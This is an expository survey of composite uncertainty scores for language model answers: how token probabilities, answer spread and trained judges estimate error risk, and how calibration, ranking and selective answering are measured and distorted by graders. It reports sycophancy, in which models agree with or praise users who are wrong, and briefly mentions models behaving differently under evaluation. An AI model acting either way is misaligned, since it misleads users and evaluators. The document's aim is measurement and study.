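# Composite uncertainty scores for language model outputs as a measure of hallucination and misinformation risk

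## The proposal and the terms it uses

A composite uncertainty score is a single number that estimates how likely one answer from a language model is to be wrong. It combines several measurable quantities, or signals, such as the probabilities the model gave to its own words or the agreement among several answers to the same question. Language models write fluently whether or not the content is true, so readers often cannot tell a false answer from a true one by its wording. A trustworthy score would give readers a warning and regulators something to measure.

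*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a composite uncertainty score to measure misinformation risk. Five researchers at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity wrote it in response to a promise sixteen AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The companies agreed to define thresholds beyond which a severe risk from their models would be intolerable unless they reduced it. The paper offers principles for setting those thresholds and applies them to three cases: weapons of mass destruction, models that behave differently under evaluation, and misinformation, where the score appears.

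### Why a score and not a limit

The case study attributes unintended misinformation to three behaviors of language models. They hallucinate, which we can provisionally take to mean that they make things up. They are sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with or please the user even when the user is wrong. They also often fail to correct a false statement in the user's question.

Raman and colleagues find regulatory caps on each of these, such as a maximum percentage of hallucinated answers, "not entirely straightforward or necessary". They cite theoretical work that finds hallucination inevitable, and other work that finds it useful for representing arbitrary facts that no pattern predicts. Mathematicians have derived bounds on hallucination rates, but only for certain kinds of facts or model designs. Raman and colleagues regard sycophancy and the failure to correct users as behaviours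 as much as malfunctions, since a company that puts helpfulness first may want an agreeable model.

The argument from inevitability is weaker than it looks, because a defect that nobody can eliminate can still have a maximum tolerable rate. The same case study cites 95% reliability as a common threshold for validating healthcare devices. The argument about sycophancy is stronger, because the rate of agreement with users does not measure how often the users were wrong.

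The authors instead suggest, in one sentence, translating these limitations into "a composite uncertainty score tied to each model output". They give no formula, list of signals or weights, and they do not explain how to convert a tendency to please the user into an amount of uncertainty. They are more specific about when the score would be worth having.

The score must be calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the answers given 90% confidence should be correct. Calibration can fail when questions are unlike those in the model's training data, so the proposal calls for developers to disclose enough about that data for deployers (the companies that build products on a model) to refine the score for their own setting. Where nobody can establish a reliable score, it recommends explicit warnings or the use of several models together. The proposal also argues that showing confidence levels to end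 users is not sufficient risk management on its own, and that the disclaimers and hedged tone developers already use make people rely on models more.

A footnote adds a limitation called snowballing, in which a model that makes an early mistake in an answer tends to commit to it and make more mistakes to support it. The footnote cites evidence from 2023, when ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 could identify 87%.

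One supporting claim in the case study is that models which hallucinate less tend to express lower confidence, which the case study treats as a sign of reliability. The footnote gives this claim weak support because it quotes a different finding, that the training which reduced hallucination also reduced calibration. Poor calibration can mean too much confidence just as easily as too little.

### How a model produces an answer

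A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one by raising the constant *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After the phrase "So long and thanks for", logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

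The system then picks a token. It could always take the most probable one (greedy decoding), but the resulting text is generic and repetitive. Most systems instead sample at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "all" is chosen about 44 times in a hundred. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the more probable tokens. The system divides every logit by the temperature before converting the logits to probabilities. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. At a temperature of 10, the four words are almost equally likely. The system adds the chosen token to the text and starts the next step from there, so a different choice early on can change the rest of the answer.

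That is the main reason the same prompt gets different answers. In practice, answers still vary when the temperature is set to zero, which amounts to greedy decoding and should remove the variation. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature zero and got 80 distinct answers. All thousand answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because computers round when they add numbers, the order of addition affects the rounding, and that order depended on how many other requests the server was handling. When the researchers fixed the order, all thousand answers were the same. Queens is part of New York City, so the two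 versions of the birthplace do not contradict each other, and any signal that counts differences among repeated answers has to allow for differences like this.

The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If $x$ is the prompt and $y$ an answer of $T$ tokens, then

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before the one at position $t$. It is tempting to read this product as the chance that the answer is right, but it is the chance that the model would write exactly this text. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of 0.35, and twenty give 0.12, though the longer answer need not be any less true. A fact that one can phrase in many ways also has its probability divided among the phrasings. Token probabilities are therefore raw material for a score, and someone still has to work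 out how they relate to correctness.

### Hallucination, factual error and misinformation

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) recounts that researchers first used "hallucination" for machine translations that were disconnected from the source sentence. Summarization researchers then applied it to any passage that the source document did not support, even if it was true. Once models began answering questions from their training, without a source document, many authors used the word for any fluent falsehood. The Berkeley case study follows this loose usage and counts conflicts with fact as one type of hallucination.

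*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests from Meta, rejects the loose usage and separates the concepts by what the answer is checked against. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the text supplied with the prompt or has no support in it. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the model's training data. (Some older papers use "extrinsic" for anything that the source document neither confirms nor refutes.) A factual error is a statement that is false in the world, regardless of the model's training data or the supplied text. A hallucination is therefore content stated as fact, whether true or false, that lacks support in the supplied text or in the knowledge the model should have.

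Hallucination and factual error do not always coincide. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the supplied text gives Google's founding year as 2001 and the model answers 1998. The answer is correct, but it is an intrinsic hallucination because it contradicts the supplied text. Bang and colleagues describe a model whose training data ended in September 2023. Asked about the latest Summer Olympics, it names Tokyo. That answer was wrong by the end of 2024, but they do not count it as a hallucination because it agreed with the model's training data. Their example of an outright extrinsic hallucination is a model that describes the book collection of a nonexistent Hong Kong shop.

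A true statement that the supplied document does not mention is harder to classify. Suppose a model summarises a news story about a company's earnings and correctly adds the chief executive's age, which the story never gave. Bang and colleagues would call this an intrinsic hallucination, and so would the people who labelled RAGTruth, a widely used collection of model answers with the unsupported passages marked. Under the definition that Liu and colleagues propose, an answer counts as a hallucination only if at least one of its claims is false according to a stated reference. A claim that cannot be evaluated against the reference is labelled "unknown", and the chief executive's age would probably get that label. To settle such disputes, they require anyone who measures hallucination to name the reference and to state which source takes precedence when two conflict. In their example, a model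 reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then answers that he is fictional and has no address. This answer is a mistake if the reference is the passage, but a good answer if the reference is the real world. Anyone who builds an uncertainty score must also choose a reference, because tuning or testing the score requires answers already marked correct or incorrect.

Popular falsehoods are another problem for the Berkeley proposal. Many people have written that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. Bang and colleagues do not count content as hallucinated if any part of the training data supports it, so a model that repeats this claim is not hallucinating by their definition, even though the claim is false and anyone who believes it has been misinformed. Raman and colleagues describe their score as a metric of "hallucination (and ergo misinformation) risks", but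 neither implies the other. The chief executive's age was true despite being unsupported, and the Great Wall claim is misinformation that the training data supports. Their calibration condition refers to the likelihood that the model is correct, which is the better target for a measure of misinformation.

Whether uncertainty tracks even hallucination has to be tested. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, compared 46 ways of computing uncertainty on four tasks. One task used the RAGTruth answers, and the other three tested short factual answers, long factual answers and questions about things that do not exist. The association between uncertainty and hallucination varied widely with the task and the model, and it was often weak. They had to use three small, older models, one from Mistral and two from the Llama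 2 family, because those were the open models whose answers people had already labelled. The result is a reason to test the link for each use, but it does not show how strong the link is in current models.

The Berkeley case study defines misinformation as false or inaccurate information shared without intent to deceive, and disinformation as misleading information produced deliberately. The distinction matters to investigators, but a score computed from text and probabilities cannot detect a motive. The wider sense of misinformation is more useful for judging a score. It covers false or misleading content that reaches people, whether or not anyone meant to deceive them. Under this definition, a false answer that nobody reads or believes is only an error, and the authors note that a model helping to write fiction poses little risk of misinformation however much it invents.

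Sycophancy overlaps with all of these categories. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) define sycophantic agreement by comparing the user's claim, the model's answer and the true answer. Agreeing with a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5 is sycophantic, whereas agreeing with one who believes the answer is 6 is genuine agreement. They count a case only if the model answers correctly when the question comes without the user's opinion, which excludes errors caused by ignorance. Such cases are awkward for an uncertainty score because the model can produce the right answer but gives a wrong one in response to who is asking and how.

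Praise is even harder to score, because "You are brilliant" makes no claim that a fact-checker could mark true or false, and so it has no probability of being correct. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) distinguishes praise of the person, the process and the outcome, and finds that most sycophantic praise is of the outcome, meaning that the model exaggerates the quality of what the user has made. Someone told that a poor business plan is excellent may well be misled, even if it is debatable whether "excellent" was false. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the models they studied represent praise and agreement separately, and that they could strengthen one without much affecting the other. A score that detects sycophantic agreement may therefore miss sycophantic praise entirely.

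### Uncertainty and confidence

Many papers use "uncertainty" and "confidence" as opposites. Others draw a distinction that matters for a score attached to a single answer. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) explains it with the capital of France. Uncertainty is a property of the question and covers all the answers the model might give, including Paris, Lyon and Toulouse, while confidence is a property of one answer, such as Paris.

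A model can be equally confident in its answers to two questions but more uncertain about one of them. Suppose it gives answer A half the time and answer B the other half on the first question. On the second, it gives answer A half the time and spreads the rest evenly over ten other answers. Its confidence in A is 0.5 in both cases, but entropy, the usual measure of how widely probability is spread, is 1 bit for the first question and about 2.7 bits for the second. Conversely, two answers to the same question have the same uncertainty, though one may be far more likely to be right.

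*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes scores for a question alone from scores for a question together with its answer. The Berkeley score is the second kind, since it is attached to each output. Confidence is the estimated chance, from 0 to 1, that the output is correct, and the uncertainty score is one minus confidence, so an answer with a confidence of 0.8 has an uncertainty of 0.2. The spread of possible answers can still help estimate the score.

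Spread has two causes, however, and only one suggests an error. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, which more data or a better model can reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question or the world. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) observes that no amount of training would let a model predict the flip of a fair coin with better than 50% accuracy. In language, aleatoric uncertainty usually comes from ambiguity. According to *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), a model can have the relevant knowledge and still give several different valid responses because the question allows them. For example, a model asked when "the war" ended might give a dozen dates, each correct for some war.

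The standard way to separate the two imagines many versions of the model, each with parameters $w$ that fit the training data $\mathcal{D}$, and splits the total entropy $H$ into two parts:

$$H(p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D})) = \mathbb{E}_{p(w \mid \mathcal{D})}\big[H(p(y \mid x, w))\big] + I(y, w \mid x, \mathcal{D})$$

The first term on the right is the average spread within each version, which Kang and colleagues interpret as aleatoric uncertainty. The second measures how much the versions' predictions differ and represents epistemic uncertainty. With the coin, every version gives heads a probability of one half, so the total is 1 bit, all in the first term. Suppose instead that only two equally plausible versions remain for a yes-or-no question, and one gives yes a probability of 1 while the other gives it 0. The total is again 1 bit, but all in the second term. The combined prediction is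 an even split in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Engineers can approximate the division by training several networks and comparing them, which takes a lot of computation for large models.

Researchers also disagree about what the second term, epistemic uncertainty, should capture. *Position* (2025), a critique of the dichotomy, uses much the same two-version example to show that the definitions conflict. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement among plausible models, it is at its maximum in this example. If it means the number of plausible models left, it is close to zero, because training has ruled out all but two. A third definition, distance from well-covered regions of the training data, can't be applied without more information. Designers of a score defined as the chance that an output is correct don't have to settle this dispute, but they still have to keep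 ambiguity in a question from being mistaken for a lack of knowledge.

### A score for one answer and a score for a whole model

Composite scores also exist for entire models, and it is easy to confuse them with the Berkeley idea. Salla, Saravanan and Kota (2026), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, propose a Composite Reliability Score and use it to rank ten open models on five question-answering datasets. It averages three components, each scaled to run from 0 to 1:

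$$\mathrm{CRS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(C + R + U)$$

$C$ measures calibration relative to the worst-calibrated model in the comparison. $R$ is the share of a model's accuracy that remains when the researchers add typing errors to the questions, paraphrase them or replace key words. $U$ measures how well the model's uncertainty separates its wrong answers from its right ones. It is the AUROC, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 instead of 0.5. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one. Mistral-8x22B had the highest composite score, 0.81, and Falcon-7B had the lowest, 0.52. Under the proposal, a model that scores 0.8 or more is suitable for deployment with minimal supervision.

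The ranking needs some caution. The three lowest totals do not follow from the formula. Falcon-7B's components of 0.00, 0.51 and 0.41 average 0.31. LLaMA-3-7B's average 0.38, but its published total is 0.57. Mistral-7B's average 0.58, but its published total is 0.63, and using the average would move it from the middle tier to the lowest. Because $C$ depends on the worst model in the group, adding a worse one would raise the scores of all the others. Salla and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure hallucination directly.

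Even with the arithmetic corrected, a figure of this kind could not serve the purpose of the Berkeley proposal. Mistral-8x22B's 0.81 does not mean that 81% of its answers are correct, and it is the same for every answer the model gives, so it cannot help a reader decide which of two answers to check. A score for each output can do that, and averaging such scores over many outputs can describe a model on a particular kind of question. Raman and colleagues need both uses. They attach the score to each output, but they also recommend keeping a model out of sensitive applications when its evaluations show high uncertainty together with high estimated risk. That decision depends on an average over some collection of questions, and a model that does well on general knowledge may do badly on the medical questions that a hospital's patients ask.

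## How to tell whether a score is right

A single answer cannot show whether its confidence was right, because a confidence of 0.8 is consistent with the answer being either correct or wrong. Testing a score takes a large number of answers marked correct or wrong, called a graded set. Researchers use it to check whether the score is calibrated and whether it ranks answers well, meaning that correct answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. A score can have either property without the other.

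### Calibration and ranking

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 800 of them are correct. A score that gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) point out in *Evaluating language models as risk scores* that the same is true of any score fixed at the average success rate. But such a score doesn't help a reader decide which answers to check. Another score might give 0.95 to every correct answer and 0.85 to every wrong one. It separates right from wrong perfectly, but it is miscalibrated, because none of the answers it scores 0.85 are correct.

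The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin $B_m$ they compare the average confidence with the share of correct answers, and then they average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\,\mathrm{accuracy}(B_m) - \mathrm{confidence}(B_m)\,\big|$$

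The constant score has an ECE of 0. The separating score is 0.05 too low for the 800 correct answers and 0.85 too high for the 200 wrong ones, so its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.21. This result depends on the bins. With five bins instead of ten, all 1,000 answers fall into the top bin, where the average confidence is 0.93 and 80% of answers are correct, so the ECE drops to 0.13.

Ranking has its own measure, the AUROC. If $c_i$ is the confidence of answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 when the answer is correct and 0 when it is wrong, then

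$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(c_i > c_j \mid y_i = 1,\, y_j = 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(c_i = c_j \mid y_i = 1,\, y_j = 0)$$

The second term counts each tie as half. The constant score ties every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5, while the separating score's is 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the separating score would still get 1 if it used 0.02 and 0.01 instead of 0.95 and 0.85.

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared difference between confidence and result, and lower is better:

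$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose an answer has a true chance $p$ of being correct and its score is $c$. The expected penalty is $p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2$, which equals $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. The second term does not depend on $c$, so the penalty is lowest when $c$ equals $p$. Statisticians call a measure with this property a proper scoring rule. The constant score has a Brier score of 0.16 and the separating score has 0.147, so the separating score is slightly better by this measure despite its poor calibration. You cannot tell from a Brier score alone whether the problem is calibration or ranking, which is a reason to report all three figures.

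### Recalibration

Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. A rule that turned 0.95 into 1 and 0.85 into 0 would make the separating score perfect, but no rule can improve the constant score, because it is the same for every answer. To find such a rule, a developer computes the raw score of each answer in a graded set and fits a function from raw scores to the chance of being correct. The developer then applies the function to the raw scores of new, ungraded answers.

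Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers:

$$c' = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(az + b)}}$$

Here $z$ is the raw score, often written as log-odds, $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$. The developer chooses the $a$ and $b$ that make the marks in the graded set most probable. A smaller $a$ pulls extreme scores toward the middle, and $b$ shifts every score up or down.

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a single adjustable number, the temperature $T$, which the developer fits to the graded set. The same operation controls randomness when a model generates text, but here it leaves the answers unchanged. A confidence of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. Dividing by a temperature of 2 gives 1.47, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.81. A confidence of 0.5 has log-odds of zero and stays at 0.5 whatever the temperature, so the method can't correct a score that is too high throughout. *When Models Know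 When They Do Not Know* (2026) uses temperature scaling for image tasks with several possible classes and Platt scaling for language tasks in which an answer passes or fails. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) found that temperature scaling was generally ineffective in tests on code revision and that there was little reason to prefer it, since Platt scaling includes it as a special case.

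Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve and requires only that a higher raw score never leads to a lower confidence. Suppose five answers have raw scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and are marked 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means correct. The third answer has a higher score than the second but a lower mark, so the method gives both the average of their marks. The resulting confidences are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. One weakness is that the method here assigns complete certainty to high scores based on only two answers.

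*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* measured the effect of such overfitting on 1,065 graded cases.

A calibration error measured on the same cases used to fit a method means very little. In the 2026 paper, researchers fitted each method separately to several groups of cases and averaged the calibration error over the groups. Isotonic regression had an error of 0.000 on the cases used for fitting and 0.108 on cases held back. Temperature scaling, which is less able to fit chance patterns in the data, had almost the same error on both, 0.074 and 0.073. When the researchers divided the data in ten other ways, the two methods did about equally well on held-back cases, so the results are stronger evidence for testing on held-back cases than for choosing temperature scaling.

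The graded set can be small, but it needs to come from the setting where the score will be used. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) found that isotonic regression often helped with as few as 50 graded answers to mathematics questions. They also found that a rule fitted on one dataset might work on a second, while a rule fitted on the second did not work on the first. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) fitted a score built from six signals to one family of models and applied it to others. In five of six such transfers, the AUROC stayed between 0.81 and 0.86, close to that of scores fitted to the target family. Calibration transferred much less well. A score fitted to Google's Gemma 3 models had an ECE of 0.343 when applied to the Olmo 3 models, compared with 0.097 for a score fitted to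 Olmo 3 itself.

Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) show in *Pinocchio* that recalibration is powerful but limited, using 1,953 answers from seven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They compared the confidence the models stated in words with the predictions of a small separate model they had trained to judge whether an answer is correct.

| Score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
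| Stated confidence | 0.610 | 0.299 | 0.326 |
| Stated confidence after Platt scaling | 0.610 | 0.034 | 0.232 |
| Stated confidence after isotonic regression | 0.644 | 0.009 | 0.231 |
| Separately trained model | 0.863 | 0.107 | 0.164 |

Platt scaling removed most of the calibration error but did not change the ranking of the answers. Isotonic regression can change the AUROC a little because it creates ties. Someone who looked only at ECE would choose the recalibrated stated confidence, even though it is not much better than guessing at separating right answers from wrong ones. The trained model has a larger calibration error but the best Brier score. Its ECE rose to between 0.21 and 0.30 on four models absent from its training, but about 100 graded answers from each model were enough to bring it below 0.09.

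### Answering only when confident

One use for a score is to decide when a system should withhold an answer. In selective answering, the system shows an answer only if its confidence reaches a threshold $\tau$. Two quantities describe the outcome. Coverage is the share of answers shown, and selective risk is the share of those that are wrong:

$$\mathrm{coverage}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : c_i \ge \tau\}}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{risk}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : c_i \ge \tau,\ y_i = 0\}}{\#\{i : c_i \ge \tau\}}$$

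Raising the threshold step by step traces a curve of risk against coverage. With the separating score from the example, a system can show 80% of its answers with no errors, and the risk rises to 20% as it shows the rest. With the constant score, the system can only show everything, with 20% errors, or show nothing.

The area under this curve is a popular summary, but it depends only on the order of the scores. In *ECUASn*, Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) consider this a major flaw, because the measure does not penalize a score that is too high or too low throughout. The separating score, for example, has an ideal curve, but a user who takes its numbers literally and accepts anything above 0.8 will accept all 200 wrong answers. Estienne and colleagues instead propose measures built from proper scoring rules, which reward numbers that users can read as probabilities.

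A developer can tune the threshold on graded answers instead of taking the scores literally. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) chose the loosest threshold that kept the error rate on a graded set within a target, then measured the error rate on new questions. When Ministral 8B, a small model, answered biomedical questions, scores based on token probabilities or on the spread of answers missed strict targets by a wide margin. Some wrong answers were rated as confident as the top-rated correct ones, so no threshold could exclude them without excluding nearly everything. A good AUROC did not prevent this, because AUROC averages over all pairs of answers, while a strict threshold depends only on the most confident few.

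Plain tuning also offers no guarantee, because a threshold may do well on the graded answers partly by luck. Conformal methods allow for the luck. Suppose a developer wants at most 5% of wrong answers to get through. The developer takes 99 wrong answers from the graded set, sorts them by confidence and sets the threshold at the 95th from the bottom. The system shows a new answer only if its confidence is higher than that. If a new wrong answer resembles the 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It gets through only from one of the top five places, so its chance is 5%. In general, with $n$ wrong answers and a tolerated rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th lowest confidence, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, and

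$$P(c_{\text{new}} > \tau \mid y_{\text{new}} = 0) \le \alpha$$

The argument holds even if the score is uncalibrated or poor, but with a useless score the system meets the target by withholding almost everything. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) takes a related approach, treating hallucination detection as hypothesis testing.

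This guarantee limits the share of wrong answers that get through. It doesn't limit the error rate among the answers users see, which also depends on how many correct answers get through. Of 200 wrong answers, about 10 will get through. If 790 correct answers also do, about 1% of what users see is wrong, but if only 40 do, the figure is 20%. To limit this error rate, a developer can test a series of thresholds, starting with the strictest, and stop at the first that fails. A threshold passes if the graded answers above it rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate over the target. For a target of 5%, that takes at least 59 graded answers, even if none is wrong, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05.

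Both procedures assume that new cases are statistically interchangeable with the calibration cases. This assumption fails when users turn to other topics, when the developer updates the model, or when the calibration cases are exam questions but the product serves patients. Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the average, so an overall error rate of 5% could combine 1% on common topics with 20% on rare ones. The target should depend on how much harm an error would do. Researchers have also adapted these methods to remove individual claims from long answers.

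### Calibration within groups

Averages can hide calibration errors in the same way. Suppose that 500 of the 1,000 answers concern general knowledge and 475 of those are correct, while the other 500 concern medicine and only 325 are correct. The constant confidence of 0.8 remains perfectly calibrated over the whole set. On medicine it is 15 percentage points too high, and a hospital that relied on it would expect 100 wrong answers and get 175. A stricter condition requires calibration within every group $g$:

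$$P(y = 1 \mid c = r,\ G = g) = r$$

The group can be defined by topic, language, kind of user, or whether the user has stated an opinion in the prompt.

The simplest remedy is to fit a separate rule for each group. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, a single temperature for all cases raised the average calibration error within groups from 0.143 to 0.210, while a separate temperature for each group cut it to 0.073. But separate rules are awkward when groups overlap, as when a medical question in Spanish belongs to two of them. In *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) used multicalibration, which allows overlaps. It measures the calibration error in every group, corrects the scores in the group with the largest error, and repeats until every group is within a set tolerance. In the example, it would begin by moving the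 scores for one of the two topics by 0.15. Valentin and colleagues formed their groups by converting each question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and running a clustering algorithm to find similar cases, rather than naming the groups in advance.

Checking calibration within groups requires grading more answers. If 40 of 50 graded answers in a group are correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 91%, so a score can be badly miscalibrated for a small group without anyone being able to tell. No method can extend calibration from groups to each individual answer.

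Even a score that is calibrated within each group may not rank the answers in that group usefully. A score that gives 0.95 to every general answer and 0.65 to every medical one is perfectly calibrated overall and on each topic. Its AUROC is 0.73 over all 1,000 answers but 0.5 within either topic, no better than chance, because the score reflects only the difficulty of the topic. Hayes and colleagues checked for this using 397 questions that some models had answered correctly and others had not. Their trained model still tended to rank the correct answers higher, which it could not have done from the difficulty of the question alone.

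### How tests flatter a score

Every figure so far depends on the marks in the graded set. People rarely mark thousands of answers by hand, so most tests use automatic graders, which make mistakes. Mistakes that are unrelated to the score make it look worse than it is. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for a grader that reverses each mark with probability $q$:

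$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}}\,(1-2q) + q$$

If half the answers are correct and 10% of the correct/incorrect marks are reversed, a true AUROC of 0.9 is measured as 0.82. If 80% of the answers are correct, the measured value falls to about 0.77, because a large share of the answers marked wrong are actually correct.

Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions have a similar effect, since no score computed from a model's own output can distinguish them from knowledge. Althoubi calculated the highest possible AUROC for a Gemma 3 model that answered 39% of a set of four-option science questions correctly. About half of its correct answers were probably guesses, which limited the AUROC to 0.735. The measured value of 0.605 is poor compared with a perfect 1, but less so compared with that maximum.

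The problem is more serious when the grader and the score err in the same direction. Many tests have used ROUGE, a family of measures that compare the words of an answer with those of a reference answer. References are often only a word or two long, so a correct answer in a full sentence overlaps with them poorly and may be marked wrong. Longer answers also have lower total probability, which many scores treat as uncertainty. The score then appears to have detected an error when the answer was correct. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that any such shared bias distorts AUROC, and reports this distortion in tests of eight scores with seven graders. Answer length alone was competitive with real uncertainty scores when the grader compared words or sentence similarity, but it ranked last when another language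 model judged correctness.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that the choice of grader can greatly distort a score's measured performance. For Mistral 7B on one set of questions, a score based on average token probability had an AUROC of 0.852 when answers were graded with ROUGE and 0.584 when a language model judged them. Repeating the sentences of each answer raised the ROUGE-based figure as high as 0.964, though the repetition added no information. But for Llama 3.1 8B, the same score did slightly better on average with the language model judge than with ROUGE.

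Researchers can also make a method look better, deliberately or not, through their choice of grader. When Ielanskyi and colleagues picked the most favorable grader for each score, one based on the least probable token in the answer finished in the top three 50% of the time, up from 12.5%. They recommend averaging results over several judges with different instructions, and found that using four judges roughly halved the random variation.

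Language models are better judges than word overlap, but their instructions matter. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared seven judges with human marks on 900 answers. When told to check whether the reference supported the answer, GPT-5.4 wrongly marked 110 of 300 answers from a Llama model as hallucinated. When told to check whether the answer was factually correct, it wrongly marked only 20, but the hallucinations it missed rose from 1 to 13. Most of the difference came from true details that the short reference did not mention, the same ambiguity that makes the chief executive's age hard to classify. Claude Opus 4.7 was much less sensitive to the wording, with 27 false alarms under the first instructions and 17 under the second. Longer answers usually contain more true details that the reference omits, so a badly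 instructed judge could bring back the length bias it was supposed to remove.

Length can also be a real sign of error. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the average length of repeated answers reached an AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, even with the language model as judge. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely repeated answers spread over different meanings, reached 0.77 and 0.73. Althoubi removed the grader's influence by using questions with a single number or letter as the answer and accepting only exact matches. Length alone still had an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.97 on open-ended mathematics, where hard problems take longer to work through. However, length transferred worse to new datasets than any other signal, with its AUROC falling by 0.08 to 0.22. Some signals that seem to concern meaning actually measure length. Counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC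 of 0.807 for one model, but only 0.474 after Althoubi removed the effect of length.

A score that relies on length can therefore do well in a test and fail in use. Comparing only answers of similar length shows how well the score works without relying on length. In *U-Space* (2026), length alone had an AUROC of 0.686, almost as good as the strongest established methods, but this fell to 0.524 after the researchers controlled for length. *UMAS* (2026), which scores the output of several models working together, found that nearly every method lost accuracy in such a comparison. Its own score fell from 0.745 to 0.693 but was still higher than the others.

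## The signals that reveal uncertainty

The signals available for computing an uncertainty score fall into six families, and none catches every kind of error. Some detect only the model's uncertainty, so they miss errors the model makes consistently. Others can catch those errors but need graded answers for training or a trustworthy source to check against.

### Token probabilities

The cheapest signals come from the probabilities that the model computed while writing the answer. Their product shrinks with every added token, so most methods correct it for length. If an answer has $T$ tokens and $p_t$ is the probability of the token at position $t$, the length-normalised probability is the geometric mean:

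$$\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\Big)^{1/T}$$

The geometric mean of the token probabilities adjusts for length, so ten tokens and twenty tokens both score 0.9 if each token has a probability of 0.9. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is one divided by this mean.

Averaging can hide a single doubtful word. Suppose a ten-token sentence names the wrong city, and the model gave the city a probability of 0.3 and every other token 0.99. The geometric mean is 0.88. If the same city appears in a forty-token answer, with every other token still at 0.99, the mean rises to 0.96. The minimum token probability is 0.3 in both cases. But the minimum also drops when the model splits probability between two equally good ways to begin a sentence.

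Which of the two works better depends on the questions. *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2025) tested both on Gemini 1.0 Pro's answers to 1,000 questions from each of six collections. The minimum did very well on real search queries but ranked near the bottom on school mathematics. Gemini 1.0 Pro is old, but there is little reason to expect one formula to work best on every kind of question with newer models.

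More elaborate versions give extra weight to the tokens that carry the meaning of the answer, or train a small model on the tokens and their probabilities together. Kang and colleagues tested LARS, a trained version, on Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini. Its AUROC was about 0.86 and 0.85, respectively, on trivia questions, but only 0.68 and 0.64 on individual facts in long biographies.

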